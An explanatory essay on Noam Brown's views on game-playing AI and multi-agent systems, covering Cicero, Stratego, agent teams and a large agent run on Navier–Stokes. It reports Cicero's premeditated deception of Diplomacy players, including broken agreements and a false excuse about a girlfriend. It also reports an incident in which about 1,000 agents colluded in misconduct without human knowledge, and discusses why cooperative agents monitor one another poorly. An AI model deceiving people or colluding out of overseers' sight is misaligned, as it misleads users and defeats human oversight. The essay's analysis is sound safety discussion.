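Here π is the player's strategy, u(π) is its expected score, and τ is what a model that imitates humans would do in the same position. The KL term measures how far π departs from τ, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. At each step, piKL makes the probability of each action a proportional to τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the action's estimated value. It averages these probabilities over many steps.

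If people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B is worth one unit more, the formula gives B a probability of 23% when λ is 1 and 86% when λ is 0.25. Lowering λ therefore shifts the prediction from ordinary human play toward stronger but less familiar play. The team also used piKL during self-play, so that Cicero learned to value positions assuming human-like play.

In 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It averaged 25.8% of the score, against 12.4% for its 82 human opponents, and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. The opponents didn't know they were playing a bot. Brown recalled that Cicero would sometimes deny having sent a message that was still visible in the chat, and people assumed the player was tired, drunk or trolling them. Negotiations lasted only five minutes a turn, which probably helped Cicero too.

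It is less clear that Cicero won by talking. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu et al., 2024) reports on 180 games among copies of Cicero in which three players could send messages and four could not. Players using the best form of communication gained about 0.2 more supply centres, the territories that decide the game, than players sending random messages from old games. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8. Copies of one program may have little need to talk, since they already share conventions. But Cicero also won nearly every game in the study's matches with humans, even though they could reliably identify it and found it less persuasive than other people. Its main strength seems to have been planning moves that worked well against humans.

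### Was Cicero honest?

One host asked Brown about the safety worries raised by a bot that persuades people to help it win. Brown replied that many AI safety researchers had liked Cicero because it was so controllable. A human-readable plan steered what its language model said, so the model wasn't "running loose", as he put it. Some researchers told him this might be a good way to make AI systems safe.

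Other safety researchers drew nearly the opposite lesson. In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) reviewed Cicero's game records and found what they call premeditated deception. Playing as France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised to defend England if anyone invaded there, and once England believed this, it told Germany they could attack. In another game, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia. After its servers went down for ten minutes, it claimed it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

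Meta's researchers had described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and one of them said it would never intentionally backstab. After the criticism, Meta told the New York Post that its researchers had trained the models only to play Diplomacy, a game well known for allowing lies. Meta's reply is a fair point about the danger Cicero posed, but it doesn't answer the objection that Meta had tried to make an honest player and announced that it had succeeded.

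Part of the disagreement is about how to define deception. Park and colleagues call a system deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of some goal other than the truth, whatever its designers intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a similar test and also classifies Cicero as deceptive, while accepting that Cicero's designers aimed for honesty.

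Both descriptions can be partly right because of how Cicero was designed. Each message was based on an "intent", the move Cicero planned to make at that moment, which ruled out one common kind of deliberate lie. But Cicero could change its plan after sending a message, and one of its filters blocked messages that revealed hostile plans. Intents also covered only moves on the board, so they didn't constrain a remark about a girlfriend and gave little control over a promise to help if somebody attacked later. The filter for messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them in a small test.

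Wongkamjan and colleagues found Cicero less deceptive than its human opponents, and according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), people lied to it more once they recognised it as an AI. Brown's point about controllability still holds in a narrower form. Being able to read Cicero's plans didn't make them honest, but it was useful for safety because it gave a developer a chance of catching the North Sea deception, which England didn't have because it saw only the messages.

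### Implicit models of other players

Cicero's planner explicitly modeled its opponents by predicting a strategy for each one. Brown used to think that any good multi-agent system would need something like this because people, unlike the rest of the environment, have motives and act unpredictably. By the time of the podcast, he had changed his mind. He now expects large models to develop a theory of mind, meaning an understanding of what others believe and want, as a by-product of becoming more capable. He thinks world models will emerge in the same way, and he connects both ideas to the bitter lesson.

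Brown offered this as his current perspective and gave no measurements. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* partly supports him, noting that systems can learn to hide information strategically without an explicit model of an opponent, though it also warns that such systems are sometimes easy to trick. Diplomacy would be a natural test for language models, and Brown said he would love to see the leading ones play each other. He hadn't tried OpenAI's reasoning models on it, and his understanding in 2025 was that language models didn't yet play very well.

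### When too much is hidden

Near the end of the episode, the host Alessio Fanelli asked how much harder games become as they hide more information. Brown explained that poker programs list every hand an opponent could hold, give each one a probability, and work out an action for each. Texas hold'em has 1,326 possible two-card hands, which is manageable. Omaha deals each player four cards, so there are 270,725 possible hands. In Stratego, a war game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, there are far too many possible arrangements to list.

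Brown put the number of Stratego set-ups close to 40 factorial, or about 10^48. That is too high, because many pieces are identical and swapping them doesn't change the set-up. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) put it at over 10^33 in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*. They agree with his main point, that the computation the poker methods need grows with the amount of hidden information, which limits them to games where little is hidden.

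But they also solved much of the problem he described as unsolved. Their program, Ataraxos, trains a network to guess the opponent's hidden pieces from the visible play. Before each move, it samples plausible arrangements from this network instead of listing every possible one, plays out the candidate moves in each sampled arrangement, and averages the results. It then adjusts its strategy for that move, using the same kind of update as in training. A move takes about 1.3 seconds.

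The training also deals with the endless cycling of the rock-paper-scissors example. Ataraxos starts with large changes to its strategy and a strong penalty for being too predictable, then gradually reduces the size of the changes and the penalty. This keeps learning stable enough that Ataraxos doesn't need to average its past strategies. Brown co-wrote earlier papers on both this method and the search.

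Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws, after training that cost a few thousand dollars. Niemeijer could look for weaknesses over three weeks, while the program did not adapt to him. So this was another success for unexploitable play, and Brown's question about exploitative bots remains open.

Search has begun to spread beyond poker. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025), from the same month as the episode, describes a superhuman program for Fog of War chess, in which players see only part of the board. The program relies entirely on search and runs on consumer hardware.

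Brown also said that hidden information is a problem for search but not for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns a strategy directly from play. He guessed that somebody could already use this method to build a superhuman bot for the card game Magic: The Gathering. He had some grounds for this in DeepMind's Stratego program DeepNash, which used no game-tree search and reached the top three on the largest online Stratego site (DeepMind, 2022). *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) provides stronger evidence. Its agent learned a real-time strategy game with hidden information by plain self-play, using four GPUs for seven days, and beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18.

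Ataraxos also set new records in the cooperative game Hanabi. But a program that cooperates well with copies of itself may still be a poor partner for people, as earlier self-play agents for Hanabi were. Brown thought extending the poker methods was less valuable than improving general reasoning, because those methods would never make a language model superhuman at competitive programming. Sokota and colleagues similarly say their method is promising only for problems, such as Stratego, for which someone can build a fast, accurate simulator. Negotiation with strangers has no such simulator.

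## The forecast of an AI civilisation

Brown's largest claim on the podcast doesn't depend on self-play. When Latent Space's hosts asked what his multi-agent team was working on, he answered with an argument about human history:

1. People in caveman times had the same anatomy as people today, but they couldn't build a nuclear reactor or put anyone on the moon.
2. The difference came from billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years, and building on what earlier people knew.
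3. Today's AIs are "the cavemen of AI", because they have had no such history.
4. If billions of AIs cooperated and competed over a long time, they could produce things far beyond the reach of today's AIs.

Brown was replying to people who say that human intelligence occupies a narrow band, which AI will soon pass through. He thinks the band is wide, because a modern society can do far more than a group of cavemen could. This argument is stronger as a claim about groups than about individuals. A child born 50,000 years ago but raised today could probably learn to design semiconductors, so individual ability may have changed very little.

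### How people accumulate knowledge

Research on human evolution mostly supports Brown's account of history. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in his book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) that people owe their success to cumulative culture. Each generation learns most of what it knows from others, adds a little and passes it on. Henrich describes European explorers who starved in places where local people lived well. The explorers were no less intelligent, but nobody had taught them which plants to eat or how to prepare them.

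In 2004, Henrich published a mathematical model of how a group's size affects this process. Everyone in a population of N people tries to copy the most skilled person. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, but the results vary by an amount β, and a lucky or inventive few do better than the original. Average skill then changes each generation by

Δz = −α + β(ln N + 0.577)

If α is seven times β, skill grows in groups of more than about 620 people and decays in smaller ones. Henrich used the model to explain why Tasmanians seem to have lost some of their tools after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Other researchers dispute how well population size explains the archaeological record.

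The model wasn't meant for AI, but it suggests what a population of AIs would need. Computers can copy a file without losing anything, so α could be very small for anything an AI can write down. But copies of one AI model probably vary less than people do, which would make β smaller. In the example above, halving β without changing α raises the break-even size from about 620 to about 675,000.

Copies of a model also share its blind spots. Suppose ten reviewers each miss a certain kind of mistake 20% of the time. If their misses are independent, all ten miss it about once in ten million cases. If they are copies that always miss the same mistakes, the figure stays at 20%. Real copies are somewhere in between, because a model can give different answers to the same question and people can tell different copies to try different approaches.

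### Geniuses on their first day

The comparison with cavemen understates the knowledge of a new model, which has already learned from much of what civilisation has written down. It also understates the abilities of cavemen, who could remember the previous day, practise a skill for years and teach it to a child.

Brown conceded much of the second point. He complained on the podcast that a coding agent would spend ten minutes on a task and then another ten on a very similar one. He said such models were "geniuses, but it's their first day on the job", and he wanted them to work like someone who had been there for six months. A year later, on No Priors, he repeated the civilisation argument and said that AI models weren't yet accumulating knowledge as people do. He said they exist for one short context window, the stretch of text a model can work with at once, and then disappear. He called the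 existing ways to keep them going very limited. He saw early signs of large-scale coordination in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and OpenClaw, software for running them, though he thought people had overhyped both.

The AIs would therefore need somewhere to store what they learn. The host Alessio Fanelli asked whether they would save reusable skills, as the Minecraft-playing agent Voyager does, or whether developers would retrain the models on the new knowledge. Brown declined to answer. A shared library of skills is quick to update, but an agent has to find the right entry and make sense of it every time. Retraining puts the knowledge into the model, but it is slower and more expensive, and it could spread a mistake to every copy.

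### A team or a population?

The episode combines two ideas, teamwork and the accumulation of knowledge. A team splits up one task to finish it sooner, and its members may remember nothing afterwards. A population that accumulates knowledge resembles a civilisation in a way that such a team does not, because it does better on later tasks by using what earlier members left behind.

A team and a population also need different tests. One can test a team by timing the same task with different numbers of agents. For a population, one could give a model the same budget with and without access to the population's past work, and see whether the advantage of having access grows as that work accumulates.

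Nearly all the evidence so far is about teams. One paper on populations, *A Society of Researchers* (2026), is about designing institutions for large numbers of AI research agents. It cites AgentRxiv, an archive where such agents can share papers, and older work on how human scientists organise themselves. Institutions matter here because an archive helps only if its readers can tell which results to trust.

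### The 2025 dispute over teams

About a week before the episode, two companies published seemingly opposite advice. "Don't Build Multi-Agents", a post by Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a team of agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One agent draws a background in the style of Super Mario, and another draws a bird that doesn't match. Each agent makes small decisions that the others can't see, and the decisions conflict. Cognition recommended using a single agent that keeps the whole history of the task.

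A day later, Anthropic described its multi-agent research system, in which a lead agent sends several others to search for information in parallel. The system beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic also reported that single agents used about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) cites the latter figure. Multi-agent systems therefore typically used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents, so the test result doesn't show which would do better with the same number of tokens.

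Cognition and Anthropic disagreed less than the titles of their articles suggest. Cognition focused mainly on coding, where all the pieces have to fit together, and Anthropic agreed that teams of agents were less suited to most coding tasks than to research.

Kim and colleagues compared single agents with four kinds of team on equal budgets, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and another step combined their answers. In the others, they reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did some of both. The table shows the single agents' average score and the relative change in that score with the best and worst kinds of team.

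| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The average change was −0.3%, but the effect varied by task. Teams did well in finance because one agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news. In Minecraft, a single agent crafted a wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the blocks and crafting. A team gave one agent the recipe and another the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did necessary work. Their messages used tokens that a single agent could have spent on thinking.

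Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. The threshold is only a rough guide, since the best team still helped with office tasks. They report that separate agents "amplified" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under a coordinator, but these figures measure extra work caused by poor coordination. The rate of failed tasks rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

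The study had at most four agents in a team, so it is limited evidence about a civilisation. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) tested somewhat larger teams of agents building web applications. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight. Beyond that size, both the tokens per agent and the total kept rising. The title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, in which he argued that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

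### Fewer roles, more messages

Brown complained to Latent Space that much multi-agent research hadn't followed the bitter lesson and had been "very heuristic", meaning that it relied on rules of thumb chosen by people. He wouldn't say what his team was doing instead.

Brown was more open in September 2026, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Noam Brown*, 2026). According to a Chinese translation by 林 (2026), in *OpenAI 刚把多 Agent 做成产品，o1 奠基人却说*, Brown said that most systems have a coordinator that divides a task, hands out the parts and collects the results. The agents below it usually can't talk to one another, even when their work overlaps. If an agent doesn't understand its instructions, it has to stop and ask the coordinator, or guess and risk doing the wrong thing.

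OpenAI's design gives agents a few basic tools and almost no fixed roles. Any agent can message any other at any time, and the message goes straight into the recipient's context. The agents work out how to organise themselves. Brown compared the result to people working together on Slack. Some agents became something like middle managers.

This removes many hand-written rules, but people still shape the outcome. Brown said that OpenAI gives the models some guidance on sensible ways to communicate, and that the models have also learned about organisations from human writing. OpenAI then trains them in groups, where they learn to cooperate. Kim and colleagues used publicly available models in fixed arrangements, so their results may not apply to agents trained this way.

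### Ten thousand agents and a Millennium Prize problem

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute set in 2000. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth fluid at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop infinite speeds in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run in some detail:

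1. On 1 September, staff started groups of agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, using a new internal model. For Navier–Stokes, they asked some groups for a proof that the fluid always stays smooth and others for a disproof.
2. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem about fluids without viscosity in around 50 hours.
3. Staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them this solution. They also switched to a more fully trained version of the model when it became available.
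4. They encouraged groups to try different approaches. Later, they used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to gather the groups' most useful ideas and put these into new prompts.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the answer 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, a public model, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

The Navier–Stokes work took about 130 billion output tokens and 2.7 million messages. If roughly 10,000 agents did all of it, each produced on average about 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or around three an hour. That is about 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents seem to have spent most of their effort working alone.

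The run had a little of the accumulation that Brown's argument requires, since later agents built on the easier solution and on other groups' ideas. But people decided when to share those ideas and which problem should get the most agents. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as working under the direction of OpenAI's mathematicians.

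There was also a dispute over credit. Scientific American reports that Tristan Buckmaster, a New York University mathematician working with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public.

Patel calculated that one person would need 4,000 years of ordinary working days to think through 130 billion tokens, which sounds like the work of a civilisation. Brown told him that the success came mainly from a very capable general model that could work for a long time and in parallel, and that the multi-agent system deserved less than 10% of the credit.

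This judgement depends on what one means by credit. At these agents' speed, a single agent would have needed about 100 years to produce as many tokens. It might have needed far fewer tokens, since it wouldn't have repeated other agents' work, but it almost certainly wouldn't have finished that week. The model supplied the mathematical ability, and running many agents made it possible to apply that much of it in four days.

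### What does another agent add?

Brown described multi-agent systems to Patel as "a way of scaling test-time compute in parallel". They can avoid the wall-clock limit on long thinking, but they lose some efficiency because no single agent has the whole context.

His example was GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026 with an "ultra" setting that runs four agents by default. On some benchmarks, four agents finish in half the time one agent takes. If one agent takes ten hours, four agents take five hours each, or 20 agent-hours in total, so the user gets the answer twice as fast for twice the price. In general, if n agents make a task S times faster, the cost rises by a factor of n/S.

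Ultra also scored slightly higher than a single agent. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports gains from 90.4% to 92.2% on a test of web research, from 88.8% to 91.9% on command-line tasks and from 71.2% to 74.3% on a security test. OpenAI didn't use equal budgets in these comparisons, and it estimated the times by simulation.

Brown said that 16 agents show a similar pattern with slightly lower efficiency. He called the speed-up a little less than proportional to the number of agents, which seems to overstate it, since four agents are only twice as fast. The speed-up also varies by task. He thought web research was very easy to divide, mathematics fairly easy, and writing a novel almost impossible.

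The result for four agents is consistent with very different predictions about larger groups. If every fourfold increase in agents halves the time, 1,000 agents are about 32 times as fast as one and 10,000 are 100 times as fast, so the extra 9,000 make the work about three times faster. If instead two-thirds of a task can be divided perfectly and the rest must be done in order, four agents are still twice as fast as one, but no number of agents can be more than three times as fast, and going from 1,000 to 10,000 saves almost no time. The 16-agent results look more like the first case, but 16 agents are far fewer than 10,000.

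A single Navier–Stokes run can't settle the question. Nobody has tried the problem with one agent or repeated the run with 1,000, and OpenAI changed both the model and the prompts along the way. Brown admitted that "we don't have very good science" on systems of this size.

Getting better evidence would be expensive. OpenAI executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At those prices, the Navier–Stokes share would cost about $6.5 million, and running it ten times would cost about $65 million. A fair comparison would also need runs with 1,000 agents. Brown suggested first measuring groups of 64, 128 and 256 agents and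 looking for a trend.

### Aligned to what?

On the podcast, Brown was hopeful about AI assistants partly because of what economists call the principal–agent problem. When one person delegates a task to another, the second may have different priorities, such as getting it done with as little effort as possible. Brown thought an AI that shared its user's preferences could do the job better than an equally capable human.

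The host swyx asked how this kind of alignment differs from the kind that safety researchers worry about. Brown gave the example of a user who wants to build a virus that would wipe out half of humanity. An assistant perfectly aligned with this user would help. Brown saw the big question as "what are you aligning towards?", but he didn't answer it.

The question gets harder with a population of AIs. If billions of assistants each served their own user faithfully, all the conflicts between those users would become conflicts between the assistants. The AI civilisation Brown forecasts depends on competition as well as cooperation, so somebody would have to decide which forms of competition to allow.

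By September 2026, Brown also had to defend OpenAI's decision to train its agents to be highly cooperative with one another. In *88小时抵一个人思考4000年！OpenAI核心研究员*, 许's account of the interview, he argued that the alternative was to train them to oppose and deceive each other. If 1,000 agents cooperate fully, developers have one alignment problem to solve instead of 1,000. He acknowledged that people at OpenAI still disagreed about this.

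In the "Hugging Face" incident of 2026, about 1,000 OpenAI agents worked together in serious misconduct without human knowledge. Brown blamed the model's misalignment rather than the use of many agents. As 林 reports, Brown explained that models pursue whatever their training rewards, so a badly chosen reward can lead to behaviour nobody intended. Cooperation then makes the agents better at pursuing the wrong goal.

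Brown is probably right that making agents less cooperative wouldn't fix a bad goal. But under his simplification, the agents share a goal and a strong habit of cooperating, which makes them bad at monitoring one another. Rewarding agents for reporting misconduct might help, provided that training teaches them to report it even when they don't expect anyone to be checking. Otherwise, developers need monitors that don't share the agents' goals or blind spots.
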